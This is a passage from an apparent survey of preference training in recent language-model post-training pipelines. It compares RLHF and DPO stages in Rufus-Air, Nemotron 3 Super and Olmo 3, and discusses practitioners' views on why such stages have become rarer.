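Other benchmarks run before and after RLHF gave slightly more mixed results. Scores on BrowseComp and a verified subset of HLE hardly changed, but the score on Seal-0, which tests questions for which web searches return conflicting results, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Chang and colleagues say this drop can't be attributed to any single stage. But in their own stage order, RLHF is the only stage between the two measurements, so either RLHF caused the drop or the drop is noise.

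The team doesn't report a safety benchmark, so it is unclear whether the stage made answers less harmful, which was one of its aims. During training, they also tracked the scores the reward model gave to answers to Arena-Hard v2 prompts. If they used those scores to choose the final checkpoint, the reported gains are probably a little too high.

The preference stage was short. The team kept the checkpoint from iteration 29, and each iteration used 768 prompts with five answers each. That comes to about 111,000 rollouts on some 22,000 prompts, so most of the 75,815 available prompts went unused. The stages for coding, instruction following, general tool use and search together used about 830,000 rollouts, and reasoning used at least another 160,000. The reward model therefore scored at most about a tenth of the rollouts in Rufus-Air's reinforcement learning, close to the estimate for preference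 rewards in DeepSeek-R1. The training mainly optimized against checkers, with some use of judges.

It isn't known whether Amazon kept this stage for Ergo, a much larger open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, announced on 1 December 2026. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes a model for software engineering and agents. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* covers its hardware, prices and coding scores, and mentions post-training only to say which chips Amazon used. Neither article describes the rewards. A model built mainly for coding would need a chat reward less than a shopping company's general assistant would, but that is a guess about Amazon's priorities.

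### Nemotron 3 Super: preferences at the end and throughout

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is close to Rufus-Air in size, with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), its reinforcement learning had three stages. The first and main one mixed 21 kinds of task, from mathematics and code to safety and chat, with 256 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. The second trained the model to fix software bugs, which NVIDIA separated because those rollouts are much slower. RLHF came last and was meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interactions. (A further step adjusted only the parts of the network that speed up text generation.)

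The reward model is generative, so this stage differs from InstructGPT's RLHF. NVIDIA built it from Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model about twice the size of the policy, and trained it on human preference data, including HelpSteer3 and votes from Chatbot Arena. It follows written principles, which NVIDIA used to steer the policy on subjects such as safety and the policy's own identity.

NVIDIA also used this reward model throughout the first stage, alongside the checkers, so preferences influenced Nemotron 3 Super from the start of its reinforcement learning. The last stage used only preferences. A diagram that shows RLHF only as a final box understates how long the policy trained on preferences.

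It is hard to tell how much the RLHF stage improved the model, because NVIDIA's account of post-training gives scores only for the finished model, not for the version just before RLHF. The finished model scored 73.9% on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 75.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 90.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both of similar size. NVIDIA also doesn't give the number of RLHF steps, so the stage's share of training is unknown.

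Two related NVIDIA models have a similar stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, mixed reinforcement learning and RLHF, but NVIDIA kept the generative reward model out of this model's mixed stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a generative reward model that compares every pair of answers to a prompt. NVIDIA adjusts the score for length and gives a short answer a bonus only if it is also good. This treats length more carefully than Rufus-Air does, because the bonus depends on quality rather than on whether a score is above or below zero.

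The prompts for Nemotron-Cascade 2 included HelpSteer3, the set on which Rufus-Air's reward model had failed. NVIDIA doesn't mention a similar problem, which suggests that HelpSteer3 is usable with a larger reward model that reasons before it judges. But the policies also differ, and nobody has tried both reward models on the same policy.

NVIDIA found that training the model both with and without written reasoning before the answer helped training converge and slightly raised some scores. But instruction following fell so far that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains from checked rewards, so NVIDIA used only the reasoning mode in this stage. This suggests that developers can't count on side effects as small as Rufus-Air's.

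### Olmo 3: preference pairs without anyone's preferences

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute released in late 2025, keeps Tülu 3's order of training stages. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that the reasoning and instruction-following versions of Olmo 3 both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR. Any damage RLVR does to chat quality therefore comes after DPO, whereas Rufus-Air and Nemotron 3 Super run their preference stage late enough to repair it.

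The preference pairs come from two models of the same family, one larger and one smaller. Both answer the same prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as the chosen one. Nobody compares the two answers, so labeling takes no work beyond generating the text. The label will sometimes be wrong, since a small model occasionally gives the better answer, but it should be right often enough for DPO to learn from.

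DPO compares the larger model's answer with the smaller model's, so mistakes that both share largely cancel. A policy could in principle learn from the remaining difference between the weaker and the stronger answer, even if it already writes better answers than either model. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers would instead pull the policy towards that model's level, including its mistakes.

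In the Interconnects conversation, Timbers compares this to a technique in image generation that steers a model using the difference between two predictions. One version uses a well-trained model and a less-trained copy of it, similar to Olmo 3's pairing of a strong and a weak model. He suspects that such signals may be more robust than people assume, and that they get little attention because the largest laboratories don't need them.

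Olmo 3 therefore keeps the loss function of preference training without the human judgments it was designed for. It is a clear example of a model that still learns from comparisons between two answers, but only weak evidence that open models are still trained on what people like.

The Olmo 3 recipe also doesn't show that DPO beat the alternatives. Lambert explains that the team added reasoning to its existing recipe rather than rebuilding DeepSeek-R1's, partly because more complicated post-training would have been more than the Allen Institute could organise. He thinks the R1 approach could ultimately produce better models, but he isn't sure it would have helped models of Olmo 3's size, between about 7 and 30 billion parameters.

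### Cleaner pipelines or fashion?

Lambert and Timbers disagree somewhat about why preference stages became rare, but they agree on the basic facts, including that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

Lambert hypothesizes that DPO has declined because large developers can generate more of their supervised fine-tuning data with their own earlier models. Olmo 3 learned largely from answers by Qwen and DeepSeek models, which differ a good deal from anything its base model would write. Fine-tuning on such answers leaves what he calls rough edges, which DPO smooths out. Examples from a developer's own models leave less to smooth. He still expects DPO to be an economical choice for teams starting a recipe from scratch.

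The other two models in this section don't fit Lambert's account well. Rufus-Air's fine-tuning data came entirely from 17 public datasets, many of them generated by DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models. NVIDIA's more than 7 million examples for Nemotron 3 Super also drew heavily on other developers' models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. By Lambert's account, DPO should have had plenty to fix in both models, but neither recipe includes it. Llama 3 is an exception for the opposite reason, because Meta fine-tuned it partly on the model's own best answers and still ran DPO in every round.

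A weaker version of the hypothesis may still hold, because Amazon and NVIDIA both added RLHF, which may have done the smoothing instead. Even after six stages of reinforcement learning on its own answers, Rufus-Air still had room for a 14-point gain in creative writing. So sampling from the policy doesn't by itself remove the need for a preference signal, at least when the earlier rewards concern other things. A direct test, which neither Lambert nor Timbers cites, would compare the gains from DPO after fine-tuning on a model's own answers with the gains after fine-tuning on another model's.

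Timbers is more sceptical of the trend. He says NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from RLHF in Nemotron 3 Super, and suspects that developers dropped such stages more because of fashion than because of rigorous experiments. His example is weaker than it sounds, because NVIDIA's account of post-training gives no before-and-after score for the stage. Rufus-Air, which came out after the conversation, is better evidence for his view, as is DeepSeek-R1's last stage, although that stage also used checked rewards. In both cases, the large gains were on chat benchmarks judged by language models.

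He also has a point about the missing experiments, since DeepSeek-V4's developers gave up scalar reward models without publishing a comparison. But they could have had a reason other than fashion, because DeepSeek had seen a policy get worse at programming as its preference reward rose. Amazon's failed trials show that this danger was real.

Rufus-Air's before-and-after scores compare training on a preference reward with no further training. They don't show whether a reward model does better than a judge with a rubric on the same prompts, which a developer choosing a recipe today would want to know. The closest evidence comes from small models, where Weng and colleagues and Whitehouse and colleagues found the two almost equally good for training writing ability. If that holds for larger models, a recipe needs some reward for open-ended quality, and a scalar reward model is one of several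 ways to supply it.

NVIDIA later dropped the sequence of stages for Nemotron 3 Ultra and moved the preference reward into the training of a chat teacher. In November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described reinforcement learning with checked or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. That description does not mention preferences.

The same study trained separate copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super on five sets of tasks and compared each with the starting model under identical settings, giving a margin of error for every gain. Training on real software tasks, for instance, raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Repeating the experiment with a scalar reward model, a generative reward model and a rubric judge in place of the five task sets, all scoring responses to the same chat prompts, would test Timbers's suspicion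 directly.
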